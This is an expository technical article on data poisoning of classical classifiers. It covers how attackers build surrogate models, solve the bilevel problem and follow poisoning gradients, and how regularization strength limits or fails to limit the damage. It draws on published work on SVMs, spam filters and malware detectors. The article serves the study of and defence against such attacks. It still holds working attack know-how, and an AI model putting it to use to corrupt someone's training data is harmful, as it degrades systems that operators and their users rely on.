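# Model Complexity, Regularization and the Transfer of Poisoning Attacks Between Classical Learners

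## Victims, surrogates and poisoned training sets

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. A classifier learns its decision rule from labelled examples, which many operators gather from sources they do not control, such as users' mail, uploaded files, or the decoy computers that security firms use to catch malware. Anyone who can add examples to those sources has some influence on the resulting rule. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) mention PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets its users confirm or dispute the result. A user who keeps disputing correct results could gradually spoil the classifier.

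An attacker seldom has access to the operator's classifier, so the attacker usually collects data similar to the operator's and trains a substitute model on it. The attacker then works out which extra training examples would harm the substitute most and gets them into the operator's training set. The operator's model is the victim (called the "target" in many papers), the attacker's model is the surrogate, and the crafted examples are poison points. If points computed on the surrogate also raise the victim's error, the attack transfers.

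### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Availability poisoning aims to make the victim err on so much ordinary test data that it is no longer worth using. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls this indiscriminate poisoning. It distinguishes it from targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants errors on a few chosen inputs and leaves the model's other behaviour intact, and from backdoor poisoning, where the model learns to misclassify any input that carries a particular mark, such as a small patch of pixels. Availability attacks that transfer are much harder to craft than targeted ones, which *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) attributes to the more ambitious goal of degrading the model in general.

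Much of the theory of transfer comes from evasion, a different attack in which the attacker alters a test input, such as a malicious program, so that an already trained model misclassifies it. The training data and the model's parameters stay the same.

A white-box attacker knows the victim's training data, features, learning algorithm and learned parameters. Hardly anyone outside the operator's own staff knows this much, and researchers use the white-box attack mainly as a worst case. The transfer attacker of Demontis and colleagues knows the features (for images, the pixels) but not the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who knows the algorithm but lacks the data and one who has the data but does not know the algorithm. Their own transfer tests use the second case, with the attacker holding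 the victim's exact training set. This isolates the effect of switching learners, but it probably overstates how well the attack would work for someone who also had to find substitute data.

### The learners and their penalties

All the models here are two-class classifiers. A training example is a feature vector $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The model computes a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Training minimizes the sum of a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and a penalty on large weights. Adding this penalty is called regularization. A hyperparameter, which the operator sets before training, controls the balance between the loss and the penalty.

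The linear support vector machine (SVM) has the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for every example that lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and it grows linearly as an example falls short of that margin. The same solution can be written as $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) + b$, where each training example has a coefficient $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Deleting an example whose coefficient is 0 would not change the rule. The upper limit $C$ applies to every example, including a poison point.

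An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel keeps this second description but replaces the product $x_i \cdot x$ with the similarity $\exp(-\gamma\|x_i - x\|^2)$, which falls off with distance and lets the boundary curve. A larger $\gamma$ makes each example's influence more local and lets the boundary bend more, so this learner has two hyperparameters that affect how closely it fits its data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) puts $\gamma/2$ in the exponent, so its $\gamma = 0.5$ corresponds to $\gamma = 0.25$ here.

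Logistic regression is linear again, but it converts the score into a probability for the positive class, $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. Its objective is the SVM's with another loss in place of the hinge:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\bigr).$$

This loss never quite reaches zero, so every example retains some influence, however slight.

The ridge classifier treats the labels as numbers and fits them by least squares. It minimizes

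$$\sum_{i}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2,$$

again with a linear score. The plain $\alpha$ here is unrelated to the SVM's $\alpha_i$; the clash is an old one, and the subscript tells them apart.

The small neural networks in this literature have one or two hidden layers. A hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds offsets and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer turns the results into a score. Muñoz-González and colleagues used one hidden layer of 10 units, while Demontis and colleagues poisoned networks with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Training minimizes the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain gradient descent, a decay of $\lambda$ is equivalent to adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the objective. Unlike the other four objectives, the neural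 network's has many local minima, so two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

The hyperparameter $C$ multiplies the loss, so a small $C$ means strong regularization, whereas $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ multiply the penalty, so a small value of either means weak regularization. An SVM at $C = 0.01$ and a ridge classifier at $\alpha = 100$ are therefore both strongly regularized. A weakly regularized learner can follow its training data more closely, which is roughly what the literature means by a more complex learner.

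Training set size also affects how strongly a given $C$ regularizes an SVM. Dividing the objective by $Cn$, where $n$ is the number of examples, gives the average hinge loss plus $\|w\|^2/(2Cn)$, so the same $C$ regularizes less as $n$ grows. Demontis and colleagues set $C = 0.01$ for their strongly regularized linear SVM both for evasion, with 5,900 training digits, and for poisoning, with 500. Relative to the average loss, the penalty was therefore weighted about twelve times as heavily in the poisoning experiment.

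### Two nested problems

To choose poison points, the attacker divides the available data into a training part $D_{tr}$ and a validation part $D_{val}$, and looks for a set of points $D_c$ that solves

$$\max_{D_c}\; L(D_{val}, w^\ast)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\ast \in \arg\min_{w}\;\mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup D_c,\,w).$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $w^\ast$ that minimize the learner's objective $\mathcal{L}$, loss and penalty together, on clean and poisoned data combined. The outer problem adjusts the poison points to maximize the trained model's loss $L$ on clean validation data. Cinà and colleagues point out that this is hard to solve because the two levels conflict, with one lowering a loss and the other raising it on data from the same distribution. The regularization penalty appears only in the inner problem, so it can influence the damage only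 by changing how the learned parameters respond to the poison.

In practice, the attacker uses gradient ascent. Biggio and colleagues copy a training example and flip its label, which then stays fixed. They train the SVM with this point included, compute the direction in which a small change to the point's features would most increase the validation loss, and move the point a short step in that direction. They then retrain and repeat until the gain in loss falls below a threshold. The direction is called the poisoning gradient, and it is hard to compute because it must account for the retraining. An attacker with several poison points can optimize them one at a time, holding the others fixed.

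Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM with $C = 1$ on 100 handwritten digits to tell two digits apart, for example 7 from 1. Adding one optimized poison point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error caused by the flipped label alone. These were example runs in which the attacker knew the small training set exactly, and the error varied considerably in repeated runs with more poison points. Later experiments use larger shares of poison. Demontis and colleagues add up to 125 poison points to 500 clean ones, a poisoning fraction of 20% of the combined set.

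A transfer attacker solves this pair of problems with a surrogate at the inner level. The victim then solves its own inner problem, with its own loss and penalty and usually with clean data that the attacker has never seen. In evasion, the victim's parameters are fixed, so whether the attack transfers depends on the victim's loss at the altered input. A poison point instead changes the victim's parameters, which then cause errors on other inputs. A prediction of transfer therefore has to account for both how the point changes the victim in training and how that change affects the test error.

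The same poison point can strongly affect the training of one learner and hardly affect another. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score determines how strongly training tries to correct the model at that point. For a poison point labelled $-1$ with a current score of $+3$, the size of this slope is 1 for the hinge loss, 0.95 for the logistic loss and 8 for the ridge classifier's squared loss. At a score of $+10$, the first two slopes are still about 1, while the squared loss reaches 22. If another victim already scores the point at $-3$, in agreement with its false label, the hinge slope is zero and the logistic slope about 0.05, but the squared loss still has a slope of 4 because least squares also counts a score beyond $-1$ as an error. These figures do not rank the learners by vulnerability, since each objective weighs its loss against its penalty on a different scale.

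A poisoning point has no effect on an SVM if its coefficient is zero. Biggio and colleagues warn that a point that starts too close to the boundary of the class whose label it bears may drift into the region where this happens, which stalls the attack. The attacker can see this happen on a surrogate. But if the point has a substantial coefficient in the surrogate and a zero coefficient in the victim, it uses up part of the poisoning budget without effect, and the attacker has no way to find out.

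### Where the surrogates came from

The idea of using surrogates is older than the experiments on transfer. Cinà and colleagues credit its use in poisoning to two papers, the SVM attack of Biggio and colleagues and an earlier attack on a spam filter.

In a 2008 paper, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled mail how strongly each word indicates spam. They assumed that an organization periodically retrains the filter on the mail it receives, and that the attacker can send mail that enters the training set labelled as spam. If such a message contains the words of ordinary correspondence, those words acquire higher spam scores and the filter starts to remove legitimate mail from the inbox. The attacker does not know which words the victim's correspondents use, so Nelson and colleagues tried two substitutes, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and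 the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did clearly more damage, because it included misspellings and slang that appear in real mail. When attack messages containing the Usenet list made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words and other tokens as all the clean messages together.

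Nelson and colleagues trained no surrogate model and did not need one, because SpamBayes scores each word separately and adding a word to the attack can only raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. The best attack therefore includes every word the victim might plausibly receive, and the attacker is uncertain only about the data. This reasoning does not apply to an SVM, where each example's coefficient depends on all the others. Biggio and colleagues conceded that knowing the victim's training set is generally unrealistic. Citing Nelson's group, they proposed that a real attacker could draw a surrogate set from the same distribution, but they tested only the full-knowledge case.

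In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues substituted the learner as well, testing whether poison computed on one learning algorithm damages another. They believed they were the first to do so. They used logistic regression, Adaline (a linear model with a squared loss, closely related to the ridge classifier) and their 10-unit network, on spam and ransomware data. Points computed on either linear model did about as much harm to the other linear model as to the one they were computed on. They did less harm to the network, and points computed on the network did much less harm to the linear models. The attacker's training data, the number of poison points and the initialization procedure were the same throughout, so these factors don't explain why the same poisoned set harms one model much more than another.

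## Model complexity and regularization strength

An operator who trains a classifier chooses how heavily to penalize large weights, and this choice could explain why the same poison harms one victim more than another. Papers on transfer usually discuss it as model complexity. Demontis and colleagues define complexity as the capacity of a learning algorithm to fit its training data, and they treat it as controlled by hyperparameters such as the $C$ of an SVM or the number of units in a network's hidden layers. Under this definition, an SVM at $C = 100$ is more complex than the same SVM at $C = 0.01$, but neither has a numerical complexity value.

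Demontis and colleagues add that only models from the same learning algorithm should be compared in complexity. The hyperparameters of different learners have no common scale, so the settings alone don't show whether a ridge classifier at $\alpha = 10$ is more or less complex than an SVM at $C = 1$. Carnegie Mellon's course notes *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) describe the same difficulty in comparing the complexity of kernel regression with a bandwidth of 1.5 to that of averaging over the ten nearest neighbours.

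For each learner, Demontis and colleagues therefore trained a low-complexity version (L) and a high-complexity version (H). In the poisoning experiments, on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, the settings were these:

| Learner | Digits, L | Digits, H | Faces, L | Faces, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, $C$ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Logistic regression, $C$ | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
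| Ridge classifier, $\alpha$ | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| RBF SVM, $C$ | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1000 |
| Neural network (victim only), weight decay | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

The low-complexity (L) and high-complexity (H) labels are relative even within one learner. A ridge classifier at $\alpha = 10$ is the H version in the digit-poisoning experiment, but it was the L version in the evasion experiment on digits, where the other setting was $\alpha = 1$. On digits, the L and H settings differ by a factor of 10,000 in $C$ for the linear SVM, but by only a factor of 10 in $\alpha$ for ridge. If the two ridge versions are about equally vulnerable, that is therefore only weak evidence that the ridge penalty doesn't matter.

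### Parameter count, kernel width and clean accuracy

Complexity in this sense can change while the number of parameters stays the same. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes limiting how many parameters a model has from limiting how large they are. Ridge regression limits their size, as do the SVM and logistic regression here. A linear SVM on digit images of 784 pixels has 785 parameters, counting the offset, whether $C = 0.01$ or $C = 100$. The number of parameters in an RBF SVM is not fixed in advance, because every training example can receive a coefficient.

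The two versions in each RBF pair share the same kernel width $\gamma$ (0.01 for digits, 0.001 for faces), so H and L differ only in $C$. But changing $\gamma$ can also greatly change a model's capacity to fit. For kernel ridge regression, which is ridge with a kernel in place of the product of features, *Measuring the Similarity between Materials with an Emphasis on the Materials Distinctiveness* (2019) measures complexity by the trace of $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training points. With 500 points and $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the trace is 250 if $\gamma$ is so large that no point resembles any other, since $K$ is then the identity matrix. The trace is just under 1 if $\gamma$ is so small that all points look alike. Results about the H and L versions of an RBF SVM therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if the operator changed $\gamma$.

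For the evasion experiments, Demontis and colleagues chose the pairs so that both versions had similar accuracy on clean test data. Otherwise, a difference under attack might only show that one version was a worse classifier to begin with. Such pairs are possible because test error usually falls and then rises as the penalty grows. In a simulation in *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020), a linear model with 100 observations and 54 variables had its lowest prediction error at an intermediate penalty. Below that point the weights vary too much with the sample, and above it they shrink too far towards zero. Two models on opposite sides of that point can have the same test error but differ greatly in how much they depend on their training data.

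### Effective degrees of freedom

For the ridge classifier, complexity can be an exact number. Its fitted scores on the training set, written as a vector $\hat y$, are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels $y$:

$$\hat y = Hy,\qquad H = X(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^\top,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training examples. The effective degrees of freedom are the trace of $H$, which is

$$\mathrm{df}(\alpha)=\sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\alpha}.$$

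Each singular value $s_j$ of $X$ measures how far the training data spread along one direction in feature space. Each diagonal entry of $H$ is the rate at which an example's fitted score changes with its own label, so the sum of these entries measures how closely the model follows its training labels. At $\alpha = 0$ every term with a nonzero $s_j$ equals 1, and the sum is the number of free weights. An unpenalized offset adds 1 to the sum.

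Suppose the squared singular values of the data matrix are 100, 10 and 1. Ridge regression then has 3 effective degrees of freedom at $\alpha = 0$, 1.5 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.6 at $\alpha = 100$. The penalty shrinks coefficients most along the directions in which the data vary least. At $\alpha = 10$, the coefficient along the direction of greatest variation keeps 91% of its unpenalized value, and the coefficient along the direction of least variation keeps 9%.

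Ridge regularization shrinks weights most along directions in which the clean data vary little, which are also the directions where a single poisoning point has the most leverage. Suppose the clean data have squared singular value $s^2$ along some direction and no correlation with the label there, and the attacker adds one point a unit along that direction, labelled $-1$. The ridge weight in that direction becomes $-1/(s^2+1+\alpha)$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 100 shrinks this weight 51-fold when $s^2 = 1$, but only halves it when $s^2 = 100$. A strong ridge penalty therefore protects well against poison along directions the clean data barely cover, and rather poorly against poison along directions they already cover well.

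Outside ridge regression, effective degrees of freedom are usually defined as the sum of the covariances between each label and its fitted value, divided by the noise variance. This definition applies to any fitting method. The Carnegie Mellon notes show that, when the training inputs stay fixed, the expected gap between test and training error is exactly proportional to this quantity. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) gives a random-input version, which is closer to what a real test set requires and falls steadily to zero as the ridge penalty grows.

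Comparing an SVM with a ridge classifier through their degrees of freedom might get round the same-algorithm rule, but Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, show that the measure need not increase with complexity as people ordinarily understand it. Their simplest example fits two variables separately and keeps whichever fits better. One would expect between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, but they simulated a case with about 5,630, because a little noise decides which variable the method keeps and the fitted values jump accordingly. Problems can arise even with ridge if the operator fixes a maximum size for the weights instead of fixing $\alpha$, since the implied $\alpha$ then changes with the labels. The formula above is safe for a ridge classifier with a fixed $\alpha$. For comparing different learners under attack it is at best suggestive, because it was made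 to describe random noise in labels, not points that someone has placed on purpose.

### How far poison can move the weights

A different line of theory studies how a trained model changes when its data change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the training objective is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in one example can move the minimizer a long way along the flat valley. A penalty on squared weights removes the valley by making the objective rise at least quadratically in every direction, a property called strong convexity.

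Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) turned this into a theorem about regularized learners in *Stability and Generalization*. They call a learner uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing any one example, from any training set, changes the loss at any point by at most $\beta$. For a loss whose slope in the score is at most $\sigma$ and a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$ on the average loss over $m$ examples, they proved that $\beta \le \sigma^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda m)$, where $\kappa$ bounds the norm of the features. They wanted to bound the gap between training and test error and did not discuss attackers, but their definition covers every training set and every example, including poisoned ones. The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the model class. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out in *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance* that stability-based bounds can hold even when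 the class has infinite VC dimension.

The same reasoning extends to a whole batch of poison points. Let $L_c$ be the average loss on the clean data and $L_p$ the average loss on the poison, and suppose both are convex. The clean model minimizes $L_c(w)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. With poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$, the victim minimizes

$$F(w) = (1-\varepsilon)L_c(w)+\varepsilon L_p(w)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

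Suppose also that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has norm at most $G$ for every example.

1. At the clean solution the gradient of $L_c$ equals $-\lambda w_{\text{clean}}$. Substituting this into the gradient of $F$ leaves $\varepsilon(\nabla L_p-\nabla L_c)$, whose norm is at most $2\varepsilon G$.
2. Because of the penalty, the gradient of $F$ at a distance $d$ from its minimum has norm at least $\lambda d$.
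3. Setting $d$ to the distance between the two solutions gives

$$\|w_{\text{poisoned}}-w_{\text{clean}}\|\le \frac{2\varepsilon G}{\lambda}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/m$, this limit agrees with Bousquet and Elisseeff's result for replacing one example, after adjusting for their different scaling of the penalty. Because the argument does not involve the surrogate, the limit holds for poison computed on any surrogate and for white-box attacks. It assumes a fixed $\lambda$, but an operator who tunes the penalty on poisoned data gives the attacker some influence over $\lambda$.

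For a linear SVM, the gradient of the hinge loss is either zero or plus or minus the feature vector, so $G$ is the largest feature norm $R$. When the loss is averaged over the $n$ training points, the SVM's penalty is $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$. With the 625 points of the digit experiment ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), the weights can move by at most $2.5R$ at $C = 0.01$ and by at most $25{,}000R$ at $C = 100$. These bounds compare models with equal $\lambda$. If the operator keeps $C$ fixed and adds the poison to the 500 clean points, both bounds are halved. The proof also requires that the SVM have no offset or a penalized one; Bousquet and Elisseeff left the unpenalized case as an open question.

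The second figure is too loose to be useful, because a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. At $w = 0$ the average hinge loss is 1 and the penalty is zero, so training never ends with an objective above 1. The penalty alone is then at most 1, which gives $\|w\| \le \sqrt{2/\lambda}$, or about 354 at $C = 100$. Two such weight vectors can be at most 707 apart, whatever the attacker does. The digits have pixel values between 0 and 1, so an image with a fully bright pixel has norm at least 1, and $25{,}000R$ is at least 35 times this limit.

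The first figure has a similar problem. At $C = 0.01$ the simple argument limits the distance to 7.07, which is smaller than $2.5R$ once $R$ exceeds 2.83. That is the norm of an image with eight fully bright pixels, and any legible digit has a larger norm. The stability limit is tighter than the simple one only if $\lambda > \varepsilon^2G^2/2$, so it is useful mainly when the poisoning fraction is small or the penalty is very strong. With 1% poison and feature norms of 10, an SVM trained on 625 points would need $C$ below about 0.32. For the digit experiment, we can conclude only that the limit on how far the weights can move is 100 times smaller at $C = 0.01$ than at $C = 100$, and the limit on the size of the clean weights shrinks by the same factor.

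Logistic regression has the same $G$ as the SVM, because the slope of its loss never exceeds 1. For the ridge classifier, the gradient of the squared loss is $2(w\cdot x-y)x$, which grows with the score, so no single $G$ holds for all weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff require bounded labels and scores to apply their theorem to the squared loss. If the features are bounded, the penalty bounds the scores. With labels of $\pm1$, the argument from $w = 0$ again gives $\|w_{\text{clean}}\|\le\sqrt{2/\lambda}$, and therefore $G \le 2R(1+R\sqrt{2/\lambda})$. The limit fails for every learner here if an attacker can submit arbitrarily large feature values, but the guarantee weakens faster for ridge because its bound on $G$ includes $R^2$. The argument does not apply to neural networks, because their objective is not convex and has no single minimum from which to measure the distance.

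### A small response with the same errors

Limiting the weights also does not limit the number of errors. A small change in the scores can reverse many decisions if the scores were already small, and strong regularization makes them small. Bousquet and Elisseeff noticed a version of this problem. If the loss counts mistakes, the stability constant can only be 0 or 1, so they had to work with the real-valued score instead.

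The following example comes from no published paper, but the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand. Take a ridge classifier with one feature and no offset. The training set has ten points at $x = 1$ labelled $+1$ and ten at $x = -1$ labelled $-1$. The attacker adds $k$ points at $x = 5$ labelled $-1$. The single weight is the sum of the products $x_iy_i$ divided by the sum of the squares plus $\alpha$:

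$$w=\frac{20-5k}{20+25k+\alpha}.$$

| Poison points | $w$ at $\alpha=0$ | $w$ at $\alpha=100$ | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.059 | 0% |
| 5 | −0.034 | −0.020 | 100% |

With two poison points, the weight falls by 0.857 at $\alpha = 0$ and by only 0.108 at $\alpha = 100$. The average squared loss on the clean points rises by 0.73 at $\alpha = 0$ and by 0.19 at $\alpha = 100$. By both measures, the poison affects the strongly regularized victim much less, but neither victim makes any errors. With five poison points, a poisoning fraction of 20%, both misclassify everything. The sign of $w$ depends only on whether $5k$ exceeds 20, so no value of $\alpha$ changes the outcome. The poison would also transfer perfectly between any two ridge classifiers, whatever their penalties.

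The reason applies beyond this example. When the penalty is very strong, the trained weights are nearly proportional to the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set, and a stronger penalty only scales that average down. The poison has already changed the average's direction. Further regularization shrinks the clean weights and the effect of the poison by the same factor, so the decisions of a linear classifier without an offset stay almost unchanged, because they depend only on the direction of the weights.

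An SVM on the same twenty points can show the opposite of the expected pattern. Without an offset, its weight with $k$ poison points is $C(20-5k)$, capped at 1 from above and at $-0.2$ from below. Two poison points halve the weight at $C = 0.01$, from 0.2 to 0.1, but leave it at 1 at $C = 100$. This is because the clean points have small coefficients at $C = 100$, which can grow to counteract the poison, while at $C = 0.01$ every clean coefficient is already at its upper limit. With five poison points, the SVM also misclassifies every clean point at both settings.

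These results assume that the attacker can place points at $x = 5$, far outside the clean data. If the feature had to stay between $-1$ and 1, as pixel values must stay within their range, the strongest poison point would subtract 1 from the sum of products instead of 5. Whatever the value of $\alpha$, the attacker would then need 21 points, more than half of the training set, to reverse the decisions.

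## The size of the poisoning gradient on the victim

The limits on weight movement cover every attack, including those nobody knows how to compute. Published attacks follow a gradient, and Demontis and colleagues predict the damage from the size of that gradient on the victim, which they call $S$. When $S$ is large, a small change to a poison point's features raises the victim's validation loss a lot. They expect strong regularization to make $S$ small.

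### Differentiating through training

Let $x_c$ be the features of one poison point with a fixed label $y_c$, and let $w^\ast$ be the weights the victim learns when this point is in its training set. For a linear classifier, the validation loss $L$ depends on $x_c$ only through $w^\ast$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_c}L=\Bigl(\frac{\partial w^\ast}{\partial x_c}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L .$$

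The factor $\nabla_w L$ is easy to compute. The other factor, how fast the retrained weights change as the poisoning point moves, is harder because most learners have no explicit formula for $w^\ast$. The attacker can still compute this rate indirectly.

1. Training ends at a minimum of the objective $\mathcal{L}$, where the gradient is zero: $\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(D_{tr}\cup(x_c,y_c),w^\ast)=0$.
2. This equation holds wherever the attacker puts the point, so its derivative with respect to $x_c$ is also zero. Moving the point changes the left side directly and also through $w^\ast$, which gives

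$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}+\Bigl(\frac{\partial w^\ast}{\partial x_c}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}=0 .$$

3. Solving for the unknown factor and substituting it into the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_c}L=-\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_wL .$$

The first factor, the cross-derivative, measures how much moving the poison point changes the training gradient with respect to the weights. The second is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The more sharply the objective curves around its minimum, the less the weights move in response. The third factor measures how much a change in the weights affects the validation loss.

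The derivation needs an invertible Hessian. The penalty guarantees this for logistic regression and the ridge classifier because it adds curvature in every direction. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Demontis and colleagues call efficient availability attacks on networks an open problem, and therefore report no white-box poisoning results for their networks.

### Where the penalty enters

The hinge loss has a kink, so for the SVM Biggio and colleagues differentiated the conditions that the coefficients $\alpha_i$ satisfy at the optimum. These conditions sort the training points into groups. Points with $\alpha_i=0$ have no influence, points with $0<\alpha_i<C$ lie exactly on the margin, and points with $\alpha_i=C$ fall short of it. If the poison point moves by a small enough amount, no point changes group and only the margin points adjust their coefficients. The gradient is then

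$$\nabla_{x_c}L=-\,y_c\,\alpha_c\sum_{v}y_v\Bigl(\frac{\partial K(x_v,x_c)}{\partial x_c}-r_v\Bigr),$$

where $K$ is the kernel, the sum runs over the validation points with a positive hinge loss, and $r_v$ is the correction for the adjustment of the margin points. The poison point's own coefficient $\alpha_c$, which $C$ caps, multiplies the whole expression.

Demontis and colleagues conclude that weak regularization produces larger poisoning gradients, since it makes $\alpha_c$ larger. The upper bound on $\alpha_c$, which is $C$, does rise 10,000-fold between their two linear SVMs, but $\alpha_c$ need not rise with it, because at $C=100$ it can take any value from 0 to 100.

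The correction $r_v$ also works against their conclusion. Suppose the poison point of a linear SVM has coefficient $C$ and moves by $\delta$. The margin points must stay on the margin, so $w$ cannot change along the differences between them. The weights therefore change by $C\,y_c P\delta$, where $P$ removes every component of $\delta$ along those differences. A weakly regularized SVM usually has a larger share of its support vectors on the margin, so $P$ removes more of $\delta$.

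For logistic regression, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model assigns to the label of example $i$, and let $z_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. Without the offset, the two matrices are

$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=C\bigl[z_c\,w x_c^\top-(1-p_c)\,y_c I\bigr],\qquad \nabla^2_w\mathcal{L}=I+C\sum_i z_i x_i x_i^\top .$$

Here $C$ scales the entire cross-derivative. In the Hessian it scales only the data term, while the penalty contributes the identity matrix $I$. Along a direction where the data contribute curvature $h$, the weights respond in proportion to $C/(1+Ch)$. Raising $C$ from 0.01 to 10, the two settings on digits, increases this factor 1,000-fold where $h=0$ but only about twofold where $h=100$. So the penalty mainly protects the directions about which the clean data contain little information, as in ridge regression.

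The curvature also depends on the penalty. An example with a score of zero has $z_i=0.25$, one scored at 3 on the correct side has $z_i\approx0.045$, and one scored at 10 has $z_i$ close to zero. A weakly regularized model gives its clean examples larger scores, so they add less curvature and do less to limit the poison's effect.

In the ridge classifier, $\alpha$ appears explicitly only in the Hessian, $2(X^\top X+\alpha I)$. It affects the other factors, including the cross-derivative, only through the weights. The one-feature example of the previous section, with ten clean points of each class at $x=\pm1$, shows how much this indirect effect matters. The attacker now clones a positive point, flips its label, and starts at $x_c=1$.

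| Quantity at $x_c=1$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight $w$ | 0.905 | 0.157 |
| Cross-derivative | 5.62 | 2.63 |
| Hessian | 42 | 242 |
| Slope of the validation loss in $w$ | −0.19 | −1.69 |
| Size of the poisoning gradient | 0.025 | 0.018 |

When the poisoning point moves, the strongly regularized victim's weight changes about 12 times less than the weakly regularized victim's. But its validation loss is about 9 times as steep, because its small weight leaves the score of every clean point far from the label. The two effects nearly cancel, so the poisoning gradients differ by a factor of only 1.4.

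SVMs have a version of the same effect. Strong regularization keeps scores small, so more correctly classified validation points fall inside the margin and enter the sum in the SVM gradient. A small $\alpha_c$ therefore multiplies a sum with more terms.

### The ascent loop

Demontis and colleagues use the same kind of gradient ascent as Biggio's group, for both evasion and poisoning. For a poison point, each pass makes the update

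$$x_c\leftarrow\Pi\bigl(x_c+\eta\,\nabla_{x_c}L\bigr).$$

A line search chooses the step size $\eta$ by trying up to 20 values and keeping the one that raises the validation loss most. The projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the permitted region, which for digits means clipping every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

The loop can run for up to 1,000 passes but usually converges after about a hundred. If the attacker retrains the model at every trial step, 125 poison points could require some 250,000 training runs. This probably explains why the poisoning experiments use far smaller training sets than the evasion experiments.

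Biggio and colleagues took a small fixed step instead of searching for a good one. Their gradient is valid only while no training point changes group, and it is hard to predict how long a step can be before one does.

### From gradient size to predicted damage

Demontis and colleagues derive $S$ for evasion and then carry it over to poisoning. They define the transfer of an evasion attack as the victim's loss $\ell$ on the altered input $x+\hat\delta$, where $\hat\delta$ is the change that the attacker computed on the surrogate. They then replace this loss with its linear approximation:

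$$\ell(y,x+\hat\delta,w)\approx\ell(y,x,w)+\hat\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(y,x,w).$$

The attacker may change the input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and sees only the surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$. Under the same approximation, the attacker does best with a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. Substituting this step gives the rise in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^{\,\top}\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\| .$$

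The inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The two sides are equal if the gradients point in the same direction, as they do in a white-box attack. The right side does not depend on the surrogate, so it limits every transfer attack on this victim. $S$ is the norm $\|\nabla_x\ell\|$. The angle between the two gradients determines how close a particular surrogate comes to the limit.

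For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues replace $\ell$ with the validation loss and $\nabla_x\ell$ with the poisoning gradient, and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. They average $S$ over different starting points.

The substitution weakens the linear approximation. Their evasion loss is $-y f(x)$. For a linear victim its gradient is $-yw$, so the approximation is exact and $S$ is $\|w\|$. A penalty on the weights shrinks this directly. By contrast, a poison point acts through retraining, and Biggio and colleagues note that the validation loss is a non-convex function of the point's position even for an SVM with a linear kernel.

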